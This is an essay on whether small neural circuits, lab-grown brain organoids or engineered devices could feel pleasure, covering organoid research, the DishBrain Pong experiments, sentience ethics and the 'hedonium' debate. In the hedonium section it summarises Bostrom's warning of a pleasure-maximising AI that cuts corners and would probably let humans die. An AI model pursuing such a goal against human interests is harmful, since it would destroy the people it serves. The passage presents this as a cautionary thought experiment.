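Nobody has found a minimal system sufficient for pleasure, and the existing experiments were not designed to find one. A drug acting in a cubic millimetre of a rat's brain can amplify the rat's reaction to sugar, but the rest of the brain was working during the experiments, and the accumbens hotspot depended on at least one other hotspot. In Shoemaker's terms, these regions might be part of the core realizer of pleasure, but they are not its total realizer.

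The brainstem is the smallest part of the brain known to produce a "liking" reaction to a taste, but it is much larger than a hotspot and was still connected to a mouth and a living body when it did so. The reaction alone also doesn't show that pleasure was felt. People with one working hemisphere and a brainstem have the smallest brains of anyone who can tell us that they enjoy something. The laughter of children with hydranencephaly suggests that even less of the brain might be enough, if that laughter expresses pleasure.

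A circuit smaller than any of these might still feel pleasure. To test this, researchers would need to keep the connected hotspots active without the rest of the brain. They would also need a sign of pleasure other than a facial expression or a report, and they don't have one yet. Recording the same opioid signals and firing patterns as in an intact rat wouldn't be enough, because if Berridge is right about core "liking", those signals can occur without any feeling. A device that copied the hotspots might therefore reproduce something that helps cause pleasure in a whole brain but leave out whatever makes the pleasure felt.

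## Neural tissue grown in the laboratory

Nobody has kept a pleasure circuit working outside a brain, but many laboratories keep other human neurons alive in dishes, as flat sheets or as organoids. These neurons have never been part of anyone's brain. If such tissue could have experiences, then tissue could have them without ever having been part of a body.

### What an organoid has and lacks

To grow an organoid, researchers usually take skin or blood cells from a volunteer and turn them into stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. In a suitable fluid, the stem cells clump into a ball, become neural cells and arrange themselves in layers. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (2025) compares this process to the growth of heart organoids, which also organise themselves and then start to beat.

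Croxford and Bayne describe two main methods of growing this tissue. Researchers can add chemical signals that steer the cells towards one region, such as the cortex, thalamus or midbrain. Or they can let the cells develop unguided, which produces several regions at once, but in random places and with some duplicated or missing.

Most organoids are a few millimetres across. According to Birch's *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), some have about a million neurons, roughly as many as a bee. In 2025 Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University reported a larger one with six or seven million neurons. Its mixture of cell types resembled that of a fetal brain about 40 days after conception.

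Organoids can survive for a year or more, but they don't grow into adult brains. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a recent review, describes their electrical activity as immature and simplified. They also lack several things that a developing brain normally has:

- **A blood supply.** Oxygen soaks in only from the surface, so cells in the middle of a large organoid often die. Some laboratories have grown blood vessels in organoids, but vessels are little use unless something pumps fluid through them.
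- **A body axis.** An embryo has a head end and a tail end, which help to put each brain region in its place. An organoid has no such plan.
- **Senses.** *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* mentions organoids that developed light-sensitive cells after many months. Those cells respond to light, but they don't form an eye that could focus an image.
- **An arousal system.** Most organoids have no working brainstem, and Birch knows of none that cycles between sleep and waking.

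The girl's isolated hemisphere lapsed into slow waves once it lost input from her brainstem and thalamus, so it would be surprising if a much smaller and less mature piece of cortex could reach a waking state by itself.

### Joining organoids together

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by growing organoids that each resemble a different region and placing them side by side. The organoids fuse into an assembloid, and nerve fibres grow from one organoid into another.

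In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University used this method to build a version of the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain. The researchers joined four organoids in a row, resembling sensory nerve cells, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, with nearly four million cells in total. When they applied a chemical that would hurt a person, such as the one that makes chillies hot, activity spread along the row. When they used cells with a mutation that leaves people unable to feel pain, the four parts no longer fired in step.

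Pașca does not think the assembloid feels pain, because other parts of the brain have to process these signals before they become unpleasant. Signals in a pain pathway are weak evidence of pain. During some operations, doctors check that the spinal cord is unharmed. They stimulate a nerve in the leg and record the response in the cortex, while the patient is under anaesthesia and feels nothing.

Other laboratories have connected organoids to muscle. Birch describes a 2019 experiment in which organoids grown for up to a year sent fibres into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the muscle beside it contract. So organoids don't have to be cut off from the world, although most still are.

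### Brain waves like those of a premature baby

In 2019 Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported the organoid recordings that have worried people most. They grew cortical organoids on small grids of electrodes and recorded from them every week for ten months. The organoids were silent for long periods and then fired in short, synchronised bursts. As the organoids aged, the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became less regular. *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy* reports that the organoids became much more active than flat cultures of similar cells, and that slow rhythms in their activity influenced faster ones, as in a brain.

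EEG recordings from premature babies also show quiet periods broken by bursts. Trujillo and colleagues used recordings from 39 premature babies to train a computer program to estimate a baby's age from features of its EEG. They then gave the program the same features of the organoids' activity. For organoids more than 25 weeks old, its estimates were better than chance and moderately correlated with the organoids' real ages.

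This shows that some features of the activity change in the same direction in babies and organoids, but not that the activity is the same. A program that estimated children's ages from their heights might also do better than chance with young trees. Birch similarly argues that the program was designed to use whatever similarities there were, not to measure how similar the recordings were overall. He still calls the result a "wake-up call" because the organoids continued to develop for as long as the researchers kept them.

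Croxford and Bayne doubt that the bursts have much to do with consciousness, even in babies. The bursts may only help the brain develop. Nobody knows when a fetus or a premature baby first has experiences, so a close match with a premature baby's EEG would not show whether the lab-grown tissue has them.

### Neurons that play Pong

An organoid in a dish normally has nothing to react to. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that gave neurons a very simple environment by connecting them to the computer game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The cells lay in a flat layer on a chip covered with electrodes, with about a million cells per chip according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment. Some cells came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

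The computer stimulated the cells through eight electrodes, varying the location and rate of the pulses with the ball's position. Activity in some areas of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. If the paddle hit the ball, every electrode gave the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the cells received random pulses for four seconds, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

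Kagan and colleagues based this design on the free energy principle. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should come to avoid whatever leads to random pulses, and so miss the ball less often. The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15:

| What moved the paddle | Separate cultures, chips or runs | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
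|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons playing the game | 9 | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons playing the game | 11 | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 20 | 42 | No |
| A chip with fluid but no cells | 6 | 80 | No |
| Random noise from a computer | 3 | 38 | No |

By the last 15 minutes, both kinds of neuron had longer average rallies than every control group. But the 239 sessions with neurons came from only 20 cultures, so they amount to fewer than 239 independent tests. Human neurons also did not have significantly more long rallies, of more than three hits, than the chips without cells.

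A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Some cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses, and some received silence instead. In a third group, the ball bounced back after a miss and the game went on. Only the cultures with the usual pulses improved over time.

This is good evidence that the feedback changed how the neurons behaved, but the neurons need not have had a goal. Random pulses may disrupt whatever pattern of activity a culture has at the time. A pattern that happened to hit the ball would then last longer because fewer pulses would disrupt it.

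Learning from feedback doesn't require experience either. Rats with severed spinal cords can learn to hold up a hind leg to avoid a shock, and the learning happens in the part of the cord disconnected from the brain. We don't usually conclude that this part of the cord feels the shock.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues called their cultures sentient in the title of their paper. They meant that the cells were "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Many readers would have taken the word to mean that the cells could feel.

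In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. They said scientists were right to have reacted badly to the claim.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, denied trying to attract attention. They said they had used "sentience" in a "deflationary" way, in line with other work on the free energy principle, where "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings that don't imply feeling. They agreed that misunderstandings shouldn't drive ethical debate, and that their introduction had left out some earlier work their critics mentioned. They proposed that papers in this field include glossaries and that researchers work towards standard definitions.

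A technical definition is often harmless, as when physicists say that a man standing still with a heavy box does no work on it. But people use "sentient" to decide which animals the law should protect from suffering, so Birch recommends against the definition in the DishBrain paper. Some preparations of brain tissue already meet that definition, although we have no good reason to think they feel anything, and a thermostat that learned when you usually come home might meet it too.

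Since then, the work has mostly focused on computing. In 2025 Cortical Labs, the company that developed DishBrain, began selling a computer that contains living human neurons. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares DishBrain cultures with artificial networks that learn by trial and error. Given the same amount of practice, the neurons did better than the artificial networks at a simple version of Pong.

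Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, have also trained organoids made from mouse cells to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. The organoids lost most of their improvement after 45 minutes without practice. None of these experiments tested whether the tissue feels anything.

### Whether a brain needs a past

The surgical cases can't show whether experience requires a history in a body, because each of those brains developed in one. Organoids can help to answer this, since nobody has ever seen or felt anything with their neurons. (The mouse neurons in DishBrain are a partial exception, because they had begun to develop in embryos.)

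A conscious organoid would show that experience does not require such a history. A finding that organoids are not conscious would be harder to interpret, because the reason might be their lack of a history, their size, their immaturity or the lack of a brainstem.

Croxford and Bayne think a history probably is necessary. They propose that only a brain that has been in a body and interacted with the world has "a genuine chance" of being conscious. They argue that even someone who thinks experience depends only on what happens inside the head should accept this:

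1. Most states of a brain, such as those in dreamless sleep or many seizures, don't produce experience.
2. So we need some reason to think that an organoid has states of the right kind.
3. Every brain that we know to be conscious developed in a body, which helped to shape it. For example, signals from the senses and muscles strengthen some connections and eliminate others.
4. An organoid develops without those signals, so it is unlikely to acquire the organisation that consciousness needs.

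They compare this to reading. A person could conceivably be born with a brain that can read, without ever having seen a written word, but we have no reason to expect it. They add that dreams don't count against this, because dreamers have had years of waking life.

Their best example is people born with cataracts in both eyes. If surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten, these people never see sharply and have trouble recognising shapes. If cataracts develop in an adult, removing them restores normal sight, even decades later. The visual system evidently needs early practice to develop properly.

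But the people born with cataracts do see after the operation, although their lack of practice makes their visual experience poorer. This suggests that a brain's history affects what it can experience more than whether it can experience anything. Croxford and Bayne could reply that these people had always had hearing, touch and a body, while an organoid has had none of these.

Some of the brain's organisation also appears without any input. In 2025 Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues reported that neurons in untrained human organoids repeatedly fire in particular sequences, much as neurons do in slices of cortex from newborn mice. This shows that a network can develop structured activity before it has anything to sense, though it is far from evidence of consciousness.

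Croxford and Bayne's other argument is that a conscious system has to represent things, which most theories of consciousness accept in some form. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless somebody reads it as one. Similarly, they argue, activity in an organoid represents nothing unless some system uses it as a representation, and they think it very unlikely that anything in present organoids does. On this view, there is more reason to worry about consciousness in laptops than in present organoids.

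An organoid's cortex might contain a map like the map of the skin in ours, but the organoid has never been connected to skin. This weakens the argument that its map represents skin because ours does.

Both arguments apply only to organoids without senses or movement. Croxford and Bayne set aside assembloids and organoids connected to robots or computers. Even the Pong cultures had an input and an output, so these arguments don't rule out experience in them, although other considerations might.

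A history might be necessary only because it causes the right connections to form, in which case a rich enough simulation might replace it. But if having a history is part of what makes something conscious, no simulation could help, and even a perfect copy of an adult, like Davidson's Swampman, would feel nothing. Croxford and Bayne don't need this stronger claim, because they allow that consciousness without a history may be possible and argue only that we shouldn't expect it.

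Researchers could test the causal claim by growing two sets of organoids in the same way, but giving only one set months of structured input that depended on its own activity. If only that set developed complex activity of the kind found in conscious people, this would be evidence that a history of such input matters. Bayne and colleagues ask whether organoids can develop such activity without interacting with an environment. They note that organoids have an advantage over an isolated hemisphere because they grow as intact wholes, with no surgically cut connections. Still, without reports from organoids, the test would provide more direct evidence about brain activity than about experience.

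### Acting without knowing

Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, propose that if we are unsure whether organoids are conscious, and might harm them by assuming they are not, we should proceed as though they are. We could then ask what kinds of experience they might have. An organoid that had sensations but felt no pleasure or pain would be less of a concern than one that could suffer.

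Their main reason is that theories of consciousness disagree. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, citing Niikawa and colleagues, reports that several theories suggest even existing organoids could be conscious. Under integrated information theory, very small systems can have experiences, whereas global workspace theory gives much less reason for concern, because a ball of cortex has no separate systems to receive a broadcast.

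It is hard to see how we could work out whether an organoid feels anything, or what it feels, without deciding which of these theories to trust. Croxford and Bayne add that if one theory's verdict were enough to require precautions, we would also have to protect plants or simple networks, since some theory or other implies that they are conscious. They think precautions require a reasonable suspicion, based on assumptions that most experts share. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues instead that scientists who dismiss the concern are doing so too early.

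Birch looks for a rule that people with different theories could accept. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence is good enough to establish a realistic possibility that it can feel pleasure or pain, and to help us choose precautions. He counts as realistic both theories that put the basis of feeling in the cortex and theories, such as Merker's, that put it in the midbrain. He leaves out integrated information theory because he thinks it lacks evidence, and he points out that it also implies kidney organoids are conscious.

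On Merker's theory, cortical organoids are poor candidates for sentience because they have no midbrain. On theories that focus on the cortex, they have the right kind of tissue but lack the arousal that the brainstem normally provides. Birch therefore concludes that present organoids are not sentience candidates, and proposes a "brainstem rule". Under this rule, an organoid, however small, becomes a candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial substitute, that regulates its arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Kathuria's organoid included tissue resembling the midbrain and hindbrain, but without such cycles that tissue would not make it a candidate.

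Birch argues that if we could remove an animal's body and keep its brainstem working, we could not be confident that all feeling had gone. An organoid with a working brainstem would be similar, except that researchers would have grown it instead of taking it from an animal. Croxford and Bayne would say that this difference matters, because only the animal's brainstem was ever part of a body. They also think Merker's theory requires the midbrain to combine information about the body and its surroundings, which an isolated organoid doesn't have. These are good reasons to doubt that such an organoid would feel anything. But Birch's rule requires only a realistic possibility of feeling, and the claim that a brain must once have been part of a body to feel anything is not certain enough to rule that possibility out.

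If an organoid did become a candidate, Birch suggests either stopping that kind of research or reviewing each experiment, as committees do for animal research, to see whether the benefits justify the possible harm.

Current guidelines are much less demanding. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many institutions follow, says there is no biological evidence that neural organoids are conscious or feel pain. It therefore doesn't require a specialised ethics review for most research on organoids in dishes, although the usual rules on donors' consent still apply. If researchers transplant human neural tissue into animals, the committees that oversee animal research must consider the animals' welfare. The society revised its guidelines in 2025, but the changes mainly concerned models of embryos.

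Under the guidelines, researchers should be alert to ethical problems as organoids mature for longer and assembloids become more complex. The guidelines don't specify what researchers should measure or what result should make them stop.

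## Building an efficient generator of experience

Some utilitarians have asked how to create pleasure using as little energy as possible. Hedonistic utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the largest total of pleasure minus pain, so they care how much pleasure a given amount of energy could produce. Committees that review organoid research, by contrast, want to prevent anyone from creating suffering by accident.

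### Where the idea came from

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman points out that the Sun gives off vastly more energy than animals' nervous systems use. Advanced computers might also run copies of those nervous systems on much less energy, and programmers could then strip the copies down to whatever produces the most pleasure. Shulman calls the result hedonium, and its painful counterpart dolorium. He argues that if a civilisation that had colonised the galaxy used even a modest share of its resources to make either, the pleasure and pain of everything living on Earth would hardly affect the total.

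Shulman's main question is whether a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal loses more offspring by dying than it gains from a single mating. A designer could ignore these reproductive effects, so Shulman expects pleasure and pain to be equally energy-efficient. He doesn't describe a design, but he mentions that pleasure may involve conscious reflection, decisions and memory. If it does, hedonium would need those too.

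Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes the design in more detail, as a warning. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to produce pleasure, and suggests several ways it might economise:

- It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, leaving out memory, perception, language and executive function (the ability to plan and control oneself).
- It might simulate minds coarsely, without the processes inside each neuron.
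- It might replace calculations that it often repeats with a table of stored answers.
- It might let many minds share most of their machinery.

The AI would take any shortcut that its definition of pleasure allowed. If the definition was wrong, the AI might leave out something essential and fill the universe with computations that feel nothing. Bostrom compares this to photocopying a smiley-face sticker trillions of times.

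Even a correct definition could be disastrous for us. In a passage that Haggstrom (2014) quotes, Bostrom says that simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die. He is reluctant to accept this and suggests that the AI could leave us a small part of the universe, such as our galaxy, and still produce nearly as much pleasure.

### What a designer could leave out

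For each faculty a designer might remove, some people or animals seem to enjoy things without it. Dogs have no language but enjoy walks. Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost most of his memory to a brain infection in 1985 and forgot conversations almost as soon as they ended, but he was overjoyed every time he saw his wife. People enjoy dreams while their senses are largely shut off. Some people who meditate or take psychedelic drugs report bliss without any sense of being a separate self, so pleasure may not require a self-model, a system's representation of itself as distinct from its surroundings.

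However, experience might survive the loss of any one faculty but not the loss of all of them, just as an airliner with four engines can usually keep flying if one fails but not if they all do. Clive Wearing, who had profound amnesia, could still see, hear and talk, and could hold a few seconds of music in mind. Dreamers have their memories, and dogs have nearly everything except language. Nobody has reported a pleasure that occurred without any of these faculties, but a person without them couldn't report one.

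Theories of consciousness disagree about what the device could omit. Their supporters have rarely discussed such a device, so these entries are inferences from what each theory requires:

| Theory | What the device could omit | What it would have to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Sense organs, language, a body | Several systems that can use a broadcast, perhaps including memory |
| Recurrent processing | Language, long-term memory, a self-model, a body | Feedback among the areas that produce the pleasure |
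| Higher-order | Sense organs, a body, perhaps even the pleasure circuit | A representation of itself as feeling pleasure |
| Integrated information | Senses, memory, language, a self-model, a body | Parts that physically affect one another in the right way, which the theory denies to ordinary computers |
| Bodily regulation (Damasio, Solms) | Language, long-term memory, sight and hearing | Needs, a system that regulates them, and a body or a substitute for one |
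| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Language, and perhaps a body | Living material |
| Representation (Dretske, Tye) | Language and, for Dretske, a working body | States that have the job of indicating something, and systems that use them |

A reward circuit alone would satisfy few of these theories. On Solms's theory, a device might not even be able to feel constant bliss, because pleasant feelings signal that a creature is getting closer to meeting a need. A device whose needs were always met would make no such progress. Its designer might have to keep creating needs, such as thirst, so that it could feel pleasure as they were met.

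Bostrom's other shortcuts have problems too. A table of stored answers could remove causal links that an experience depends on, as the cartridges did in Zuboff's story. A coarse simulation might be enough for a functionalist who thinks that only the signals between neurons matter, but not for Seth. Minds that shared most of their machinery might also share most of their pleasure, in which case there would be less pleasure in total than if each mind had its own.

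### A happy state with nothing to be happy about

Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that a copied state of happiness might not be happiness. He first considers a very crude program that keeps increasing a number labelled "My_happiness" and repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe extreme misery. Armstrong concludes that the label means nothing unless something connects it to the world.

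Armstrong illustrates this by comparing Napoleon commanding a battle, artificial copies of his mind doing the same in real or virtual surroundings, and a brain that forms by chance and happens to go through exactly the same states. He thinks Napoleon and the copies have real thoughts about soldiers, because there are real or virtual soldiers for them to think about, and their predictions are often right. The states of the brain formed by chance correspond to nothing around it.

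He proposes three checks for whether a system's symbols mean anything. The system should make reasonably good predictions. Its whole network of symbols should be so complicated that only one interpretation makes sense. And its concepts should behave as those concepts ought to, preferably in ways the programmers didn't build in. For instance, nostalgia for childhood should arise when the system comes across a house like the one it grew up in.

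Armstrong thinks these checks would make hedonium much larger than people expect. If a happy state included building on a happy memory, the program would have to store and retrieve many memories each time it ran. A memory system that never ran wouldn't help, because someone could replace its contents without affecting what the program did. If the state included expecting more happiness, the expectation would have to be sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but in a program that repeats identically, it would be always right or always wrong. And if part of someone's happiness was the thought that she could explore, she couldn't have that part in a universe filled with copies of herself.

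He therefore ends up with many varied agents who explore, choose and interact, and who are very happy. He says he probably wouldn't object to creating them, but he doubts "hedonium" is the right word for them.

The argument works well against the crude program, because nobody thinks writing "happiness" in a computer's memory makes the computer happy. It is weaker against a device that copies the physical process behind pleasure. A toothache wouldn't become pleasant if everyone called it "delight", and a baby enjoys being tickled before it has a word for anything. Someone also replied to Armstrong that mathematicians can reason about circles and lines that exist nowhere in the world.

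But one version of his argument doesn't depend on words. Suppose a small circuit contains a signal that can be high or low. In an animal, we might call the high signal pleasure if the animal tries to prolong it, or pain if the animal tries to end it. If the circuit is connected to nothing, and nothing inside it acts to prolong or end the signal, it is hard to say why a high signal should be pleasant and not painful. Someone who thinks pleasure is an intrinsic quality of certain brain activity can answer that the activity itself makes the difference. A functionalist would have to add enough of the surrounding system to give the signal a positive role.

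In the comments on Armstrong's post, Kaj Sotala replied that Armstrong was discussing what intelligence and meaning require, which may not be what felt happiness requires. Sotala added that if happiness did need a fairly complex mind, this would only limit how much pleasure could fit into the universe. Sotala saw no obvious reason why the mind would have to be as complex as a human's, since an animal could probably be just as happy. Armstrong answered that the minimum might be more than a human mind, because it would have to include surroundings complex enough to give the mind's symbols meaning.

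Sotala's second reply seems right but incomplete. If happiness required something as complex as a mouse and its cage, a designer could still make hedonium, though it would take more resources than a bare circuit. Armstrong's answer implies that it would take even more, without showing that it is impossible. But if each mind needs a different life and a world to live it in, the designer loses much of the efficiency, which came from mass-producing one happy moment.

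Another reply appealed to wireheading, the direct stimulation of a brain's reward system. We could presumably produce a lot of pleasure by wireheading people, or even human brains without bodies, although they would have few experiences that most of us would call worthwhile. It would then be surprising if a computer could produce pleasure only by creating agents with rich and rewarding lives. Armstrong asked in response whether these people, if they never used their memories and so could be lobotomised without changing anything, were not already lobotomised.

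Armstrong's question could help his opponents. If removing an unused memory system changed nothing, a smaller brain could have the same pleasure as a whole one. Armstrong could say that neither brain was happy in the way he cares about, but he would then be talking about something more than pleasure. Still, a wireheaded person has a whole brain, so the example supports the possibility of pleasure without a rich life, but not of pleasure in a small device.

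### Whether a circuit has to want its pleasure

How much the device needs also depends on what makes a feeling pleasant. The philosopher Chris Heathwood thinks a sensation is pleasant, roughly, if the person who has it wants to be having it. On this view, the warmth of a bath is a pleasure only because you want to be feeling it. Fred Feldman also treats pleasure as an attitude, but thinks its basic form is being pleased about something, such as a friend's good news.

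Ben Bramble finds it odd to call being pleased about something a pleasure, though he accepts that it may cause one. He thinks an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels.

The main difficulty for Bramble is that pleasures don't seem to share a feeling. It is hard to find one common to the taste of a peach, a good joke and the relief of taking off tight shoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* mentions that very different pleasures may have nothing in common except being good or attractive. Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, adds that if pleasure and pain are just kinds of sensation, it is hard to explain why they are opposites, since a sensation like the smell of coffee has no opposite. A theory like Heathwood's can explain this easily, because wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting it to stop.

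But Heathwood's theory has problems too. When we say that one thing gave us more pleasure than another, the difference doesn't always seem to be only in how strongly we wanted them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. It is also natural to think that you want to stay in the bath because it feels good, rather than the other way around.

If Heathwood is right, a pleasure device must produce both a sensation and a desire to be having that sensation. An urge for more stimulation, like the one B-19 may have felt when he pressed his button, wouldn't be enough, because wanting the next burst of current is different from wanting the feeling you have now. The desire might still be easy to build. If wanting a sensation only means tending to keep it going, a circuit that sustains its own signal would count as wanting it. If wanting a sensation requires being a creature that has goals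 and can act on them, the device would have to be more like an animal.

If Bramble's view is right, the designer doesn't have to add a desire, but the device still might not be small. The quality that makes experiences pleasant might depend on activity across much of the brain, as the experience of seeing a face seems to.

Bramble also explains why a hedonist might not mind how little else the device contained. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), he defines hedonism as the view that if two beings felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives, neither was better off in any way. By this definition, a circuit that had exactly the pleasures and pains of a woman who raised a family and wrote novels would be just as well off as she was.

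That circuit might have to be very complicated. Joe Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, expects the best possible pleasure to feel like something vast and full of life, laughter and love, and thinks people are wrong to picture it as "a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip". If that feeling requires memories or a sense of other people, the best pleasures may be among those that take the most resources to produce.

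### The illusionist proposal

In *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, the blogger jacktlab proposes trying to make hedonium. Illusionists accept that a burned finger hurts, but they deny that the pain has the special properties many philosophers attribute to experience, such as being non-physical, completely private and impossible to describe. In jacktlab's version of illusionism, pain is a physical state of the brain, and we misjudge its nature because the brain represents its own activity in a simplified way, as a map shows buildings as flat.

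If this is true, we don't have to find out which physical processes "generate" pleasure as something extra. Under this proposal, looking for such processes would be like looking for a vital force in living things. Once biologists had explained reproduction, self-repair and so on, they needed no further ingredient to explain what made an organism alive. Researchers would instead ask what a system can distinguish, what it seeks and avoids, what it remembers, how it represents itself, and how all of these affect one another.

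The project would have four steps:

1. Collect what philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have found out about pleasant and unpleasant experiences.
2. List indicators that such an experience is occurring, as other researchers have done for consciousness in general.
3. Use them to design working models of pleasure and pain, and look for the same mechanisms in present and future AI systems.
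4. Build the models of pleasure, if that is cheap.

The first three steps would be useful even if nobody took the fourth. jacktlab wants them done soon because developers may otherwise build AI systems that suffer but can't express it. jacktlab claims only that happiness is good and that we should make more of it if we can do so without giving up much else, not that we should fill the universe with hedonium. jacktlab puts the probability of illusionism at about 60%, but argues that the research would be worthwhile even if illusionism is false, since nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is closely connected to physical processes.

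Illusionism removes one obstacle to the project but leaves open how small the device can be. Illusionists might agree about everything a circuit does and still disagree about whether it is pleasure, just as biologists can agree about everything a virus does and still disagree about whether it is alive. The proposal partly covers this problem, since it includes the question of which features of pleasure matter morally. People curse when they are hurt, for example, but cursing is presumably not what makes pain bad. A tiny circuit would be enough if all that mattered were a simple tendency to prolong a state, but the device would have to be closer to an animal if pleasure had to affect memory and plans.

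A critic also objected that the proposal makes illusionism sound milder than it is. Keith Frankish, whose work the proposal draws on, has written that the felt qualities of experience don't exist, and that we should explain why we believe they do. The critic argued that the project would then be to build something that falsely believes it feels pleasure. The blogger could reply that what we call enjoying chocolate still exists after we give up our mistaken theory of it. But if Frankish is right, anyone who thinks pleasure is good because of its felt quality would have no reason to build the device.

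A reader asked the blogger how anyone would test whether the device had worked. The blogger answered that once neuroscience was complete, it would explain why people report pleasure, and we could then check whether the device had left anything out. This check might work for a copy of a whole person, but it would work less well for a device designed to leave things out, because we would still have to decide which of the missing parts mattered.

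### What one kilowatt could run

Despite all this uncertainty, some people find small circuits attractive because a given amount of power could run many more of them than whole brains. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so one kilowatt could power 50 brains or, at 10 watts each, 100 hemispheres. If a pleasure circuit needed 1% of a brain's power, or 0.2 watts, one kilowatt could run 5,000 of them. The 1% is only illustrative, since nobody has built such a circuit or measured what it would use, and the figures leave out the energy for pumps and cooling.

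Suppose that every system that works has one pleasant experience at a time, and that all these experiences count equally. If we are sure that the brains would work, they give us 50 experiences. If the chance that a circuit is enough for pleasure is p, the expected number from the circuits is 5,000 × p. This is more than 50 if

p > 50 ÷ 5,000 = 1%.

The hemispheres would need more than a 50% chance of working. That looks optimistic given the slow waves in the isolated hemispheres of Colombo's patients, unless the designer could replace the brainstem's input.

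Someone might seriously doubt that the circuits would work and still put the chance above 1%. At 2%, the expected number of pleasant experiences is 100, twice as many as from the brains. But the circuits are all alike, so either all 5,000 work or none do, and there is a 98% chance of getting no pleasant experiences.

We can also easily overestimate p. A circuit might need to produce pleasure and not just an urge, do so without the rest of the brain, and do so without ever having been part of an animal. If each of these had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8%, and the brains would be the better choice. At 30% each, it would be 2.7%, and the circuits would be better. Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to choose between 20% and 30%.

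The result also depends on the other assumptions:

| Assumption about the circuits | Value of 1 kW if the circuits work, in brain-sized pleasures | Chance of working that would beat 50 brains |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses 0.2 W, and all pleasures count equally | 5,000 | Over 1% |
| All of them share one 100 W system that keeps them active | 4,500 | Over 1.1% |
| Each needs its own supporting system, using another 10% of a brain's power | About 450 | Over 11% |
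| Each needs all the rest of a brain | 50 | They can only equal the brains |
| Each pleasure is a tenth as intense as a brain's | 500 | Over 10% |
| Each pleasure is ten times as intense as a brain's | 50,000 | Over 0.1% |

If brainstem activity only causes pleasure, thousands of circuits might share one source of stimulation, as in the second row. If that activity is part of the pleasure, each circuit probably needs its own source, as in the third. If the rest of the brain is also part of the pleasure, the designer saves nothing. If pleasure requires a whole living body, one kilowatt could support only about ten people, since a person at rest uses roughly 100 watts.

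The same calculation applies to circuits smaller than 1% of a brain. If a circuit used a ten-thousandth of a brain's power, one kilowatt could run 500,000 of them, and they would need only a 0.01% chance of working. The calculation favours ever smaller circuits unless the chance that they work falls at least as fast as their size. We should be suspicious of this result because our estimates of very small chances are mostly guesses.

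### Whether there is anything to add up

Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, doubts that it makes sense to talk about units of pleasure per joule. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, supposing we measure them in "fearons" and "pridons". We can't answer without knowing what one fearon is, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure. One proposal defines a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference that someone can notice, but a machine might produce huge numbers of these differences without seeming to feel any better than we do.

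Knutsson also points out that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest total pleasure, which might come from a few intense pleasures or from many mild ones. So hedonium wouldn't necessarily be ecstatic, and could be a row of 5,000 circuits that are each slightly content.

Shulman suggests comparing pleasures by the choices creatures make and by the number of neurons involved, or whatever replaces neurons in a machine. A bare circuit makes no choices, so only the second measure could apply to it. If we counted every neuron and a circuit had 1% as many as a brain, 5,000 circuits would be worth only as much as 50 brains. Any doubt about whether the circuits feel pleasure would then make them a worse choice than the brains. The circuits keep their advantage only if most of a brain's neurons add nothing to how much pleasure it feels.

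The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists related open questions. One is whether to measure how long an experience lasts by the clock or by how long it seems to last. If a circuit ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, a second of its pleasure might count as one second or as about 17 minutes. The agenda also mentions that consciousness may come in degrees, so two pains of the same intensity might differ in how conscious they are. A faintly conscious circuit's pleasure might count for less, even if it were intense.

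### Whether identical copies count

The most efficient way to run 5,000 circuits would probably be to put them all in the same state. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, the 5,000 circuits together have only one pleasant experience. Fifty brains in different states would then be better, even if the circuits were certain to produce experiences.

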